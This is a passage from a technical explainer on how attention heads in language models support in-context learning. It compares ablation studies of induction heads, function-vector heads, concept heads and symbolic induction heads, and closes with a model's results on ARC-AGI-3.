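These examples show that an induction head can do more than copy, but not how much a large model depends on such heads. Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but they rated their evidence for this as only correlational.

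Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, provided causal evidence from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. In one task, a string of four letters has the label "Foo" if two letters alternate, as in X H X H, and "Bar" if the letters are random. The prompt contains ten labelled strings and a new one for the model to label. Crosbie and Shutova took the heads with the highest induction scores and replaced each head's output with its average on ordinary text. As a control, they did the same to random heads from the same layers. The table gives Llama's accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50.

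| Pattern to recognise | Intact model | Top 1% of induction heads removed | 1% random heads removed | Top 3% of induction heads removed | 3% random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters (X H X H) | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| One letter, then another three times (V D D D) | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Mirrored letters (X B V B X) | 80.4 | 53.0 | 74.6 | 50.7 | 71.5 |
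| Fruit and animal, or furniture and profession | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |

The damage on the letter tasks is remarkable because 1 percent of Llama's heads is only about ten. The heads also mattered for more ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is subjective. On that task, removing the top 1 percent cut the benefit Llama got from ten examples by 64 percent, while removing random heads cut it by 12 percent.

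Crosbie and Shutova also tested leaving the heads in place but stopping them from attending to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, such as the labels after earlier colons. On the alternating letters, this hurt Llama's performance about four fifths as much as removing the top 1 percent of heads. In InternLM2, it hurt performance more than removing them.

In all of these tasks, however, the answer is one of a few labels that the prompt has already used several times, whereas the antonym prompt contains no such label to copy. A head that attends to what followed earlier colons can copy either "Foo" or "Bar", and it only has to favour the label of the examples most like the new one.

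### Function-vector heads

A different kind of head seems better suited to antonyms. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method for finding heads that carry information about the task itself:

1. Record a head's average output at the end of many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms.
2. Take a new prompt and shuffle the answers in its examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
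3. Replace the head's output on this prompt with the recorded average, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The function-vector score is therefore

score = P(correct answer, with the average inserted) − P(correct answer, without it).

A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads. If researchers add the function vector for antonyms to the residual stream, the model can produce antonyms even when the prompt contains no examples of them. The vector is an average over many different words, so it can't simply contain the answer to one question.

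Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored function-vector heads on 26 tasks and measured how removing heads affected performance on 19 other tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In seven of the models, the top 2 percent of induction heads and the top 2 percent of function-vector heads did not overlap. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 percent.

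Induction and function-vector scores were still correlated. In most models, the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 percent of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked similarly high on function-vector score. Removing many induction heads therefore also removes heads that carry some task information. To separate the two effects, Yin and Steinhardt spared the top 2 percent of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and spared the top 2 percent of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

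With this control, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered few-shot accuracy only about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy a great deal, and the difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size. In the smallest model, removing either kind had about the same effect.

Yin and Steinhardt suggest that earlier ablations attributed effects of function-vector heads to induction heads. But overlap alone probably can't explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. If the two top groups have no heads in common, sparing one group makes no difference until more than 2 percent of heads are removed, yet removing 1 percent was enough to severely impair Llama on the letter tasks. Llama-3-8B wasn't among Yin and Steinhardt's models and may have more overlap. The choice of tasks is another likely reason for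 the different results, since all of Crosbie and Shutova's tasks had labels to copy and many of Yin and Steinhardt's did not.

Blocking attention from the colons to the labels can't distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads either. Both attend mostly to the labels in the examples, so the block would disable both.

Yin and Steinhardt's comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads because it ranks them by their effect on few-shot tasks, but ranks induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. Scoring and testing the heads on separate tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't remove it. Function-vector heads also may not all help. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by their sensitivity to the labels in the examples, and found that some of them work against the correct answer.

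The order in which the heads form suggests that induction may matter more during training than afterwards. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to improve at about the same time as the induction heads appeared. Many function-vector heads began with high induction scores, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They propose testing this by removing induction heads during training, but haven't done so.

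### Few-shot accuracy and falling loss

Much of the dispute comes from measuring in-context learning in two ways. Olsson and colleagues used the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, while Yin and Steinhardt mainly used accuracy on few-shot tasks. When Yin and Steinhardt also measured the difference in loss, they found the opposite of their few-shot result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the difference more than removing function-vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models.

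Measuring in-context learning by the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens can hide damage to a model's predictions. If removing one set of heads raises the loss by 0.3 nats at both tokens, the difference stays the same, so these heads seem to have no role in in-context learning. If removing another set raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.25 at the 500th, the difference shrinks by 0.2, even though the loss at the 500th token rises less than in the first case. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most of the other heads even increased in-context learning by this measure. They suggest that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more tokens for the context to help with.

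In October 2026, Kapl and colleagues applied both measures to three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary transformer with 36 layers, the model that grew by duplicating its own layers, and a looped model that runs eight of its layers twice. They removed heads by Yin and Steinhardt's method, including the control for overlap.

In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while removing induction heads caused the larger drop in the difference in loss. The grown and looped models still relied on induction heads more than the ordinary model did. Removing a larger share of induction heads lowered both measures further in these two models than in the ordinary one.

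Kapl and colleagues also removed 9 percent of the heads and measured the loss at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while that from removing induction heads kept growing along the text. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens. In the ordinary model, function-vector heads remained more important throughout, even though removing induction heads had the larger effect on the difference in loss, as in the invented example above.

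Few-shot performance improved during training. The difference in loss between early and late tokens shrank, however, because the models improved more on the early ones. A model with a smaller difference can therefore be better at learning from examples.

The grown model relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, but it was no worse at few-shot tasks. It solved more grade-school maths problems, and its lead widened with more examples. The researchers trained only one language model of each design at each size, so some of the differences between designs may be due to chance.

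### Matching by meaning

A head can also follow something like the induction rule without matching exact tokens. *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (2024) studies heads that capture "part-whole, usage, and category-instance relationships", as the survey *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (2024) puts it. The head that responds most strongly to a relationship can change with the context, and some heads respond to several relationships.

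*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) argues that language models have two routes for copying text. Token induction heads copy one token at a time, while concept induction heads copy the meaning of a whole word. To find concept heads, the researchers looked for heads whose outputs affect a prediction two steps ahead. If a model splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", a head that promotes "ax" before the model has reached "w" is probably carrying the whole word. Concept heads tend to attend to the last token of a word, whereas token heads attend to the next token to be copied.

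The researchers then gave four models a list of ten words followed by the start of a second list, which contained translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. In Llama-2-7B, removing token heads ruined the copying of random tokens but had little effect on the tasks that depend on meaning. Removing concept heads lowered accuracy on translations, synonyms and antonyms but left exact copying intact. The model could still copy English words after either removal, since either type of head is enough for that task. The separation was less clear in Pythia-6.9B.

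Llama-2-7B paraphrased a sentence it was supposed to copy after its 32 strongest token heads were removed, turning "my comments to his lines" into "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8B rewrote a Python loop in a more compact form. A model with damaged literal induction can therefore still reuse the content of its context but not the exact wording.

Concept heads and function-vector heads also have different roles in translation. Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of concept heads from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian, and inserted them into a prompt that translated another word from Japanese to Chinese. Llama-2-7B then output the Chinese word for "child". Inserting the outputs of function-vector heads from another prompt changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning. In the antonym prompt, concept heads might similarly supply the meaning of "early",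 and function-vector heads the instruction to give its opposite.

### Matching by role

Some rules don't depend on meaning at all. In the following prompt, the third word of each line repeats the first, and a bar marks the start of a new line:

cat ^ lamp ^ cat | river ^ seven ^ river | blue ^ stone ^

The answer is "blue". A head that matches the last caret to earlier ones finds the words after them, "lamp", "cat", "seven", "river" and "stone", but not "blue", which follows a line break. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B on this pattern, called ABA, and on ABB, in which the third word repeats the second. With random words and two examples, the model answered correctly 95 percent of the time.

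They traced the answer to three groups of heads:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the words in each example and mark the third by its role, as an A or a B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the next word.
3. In later layers, retrieval heads find the word with that role in the unfinished line and copy it.

To separate roles from words, the researchers used pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. For example, "cat lamp cat" and "lamp cat cat" both end in "cat", but it is an A in the first and a B in the second. Copying the outputs of the first two groups of heads from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer that the other rule would give. Removing the strongest heads in any of the three groups quickly brought the probability of the correct answer close to zero, while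 removing control heads from the same layers did so only when almost all of them were gone. The heads' outputs still contained traces of the particular words, so the roles weren't perfectly abstract.

Across all heads, the symbolic induction score correlated only weakly with the ordinary induction score (0.13) but strongly with the function-vector score (0.82). The dispute over in-context learning is therefore partly about what counts as induction. If induction includes prediction over abstract roles, many function-vector heads may qualify, and the broad idea of Olsson and colleagues looks more plausible. But they also proposed that the heads that copy random tokens make these abstract predictions, and the weak correlation is evidence against that for this task.

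*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) tested the link to function vectors by intervening in Gemma 2-2B. Adding a function vector to prompts without examples raised accuracy from 1 to 86 percent on ABA and from 11 to 89 percent on ABB, while random vectors of the same size didn't help. Removing the retrieval heads cut these scores to 13 and 29 percent. Removing the symbolic induction heads lowered the ABA score only to 65 percent and left the ABB score unchanged. We would expect this if the vector largely replaces the output of the symbolic induction heads but the model still needs the retrieval heads to turn a role into a word.

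A rule can also be a calculation. If a prompt gives the examples 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 + 2 = 5, the consistent answer to 3 + 3 is 7, which appears in neither example. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a circuit that infers the extra step of adding one. Several heads each contribute a different part of the function, whereas an ordinary induction head could only supply a fixed answer.

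Transformers can apply an abstract rule without symbolic induction heads. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB with a single example in each prompt. The models formed symbol abstraction heads but no symbolic induction heads. Instead, they transformed the vector at the last position according to the rule, so that the output layer could read the right word from it.

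Li and Webb tested for abstract roles by swapping the internal representation of A for that of B and measuring how often the answer switched to the other rule. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, it switched 5 percent of the time in models trained on two rules and 95 percent in models trained on ten. The models trained on two rules still solved new examples of the task, so a correct answer doesn't prove that a model represents the rule abstractly. With a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens, the answer switched almost every time even in models trained on two rules. Networks with no attention heads also learned abstract roles, which suggests that varied training data matter more than the attention mechanism.

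### From a single prediction to a whole model

Most of these experiments measure what a model can do in one prediction, or a few in a row. As with chains of lookups, a limit on one head or one prediction doesn't necessarily limit the whole model, because a current model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, describes how the model wrote the mechanics of these environments as logical rules in its own shorthand. The model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of the levels.

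The model scored 62.7 percent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9 percent with a setup that also preserved its reasoning between requests. Neither score is evidence that an induction head, or any other single circuit, can infer such rules in one step.
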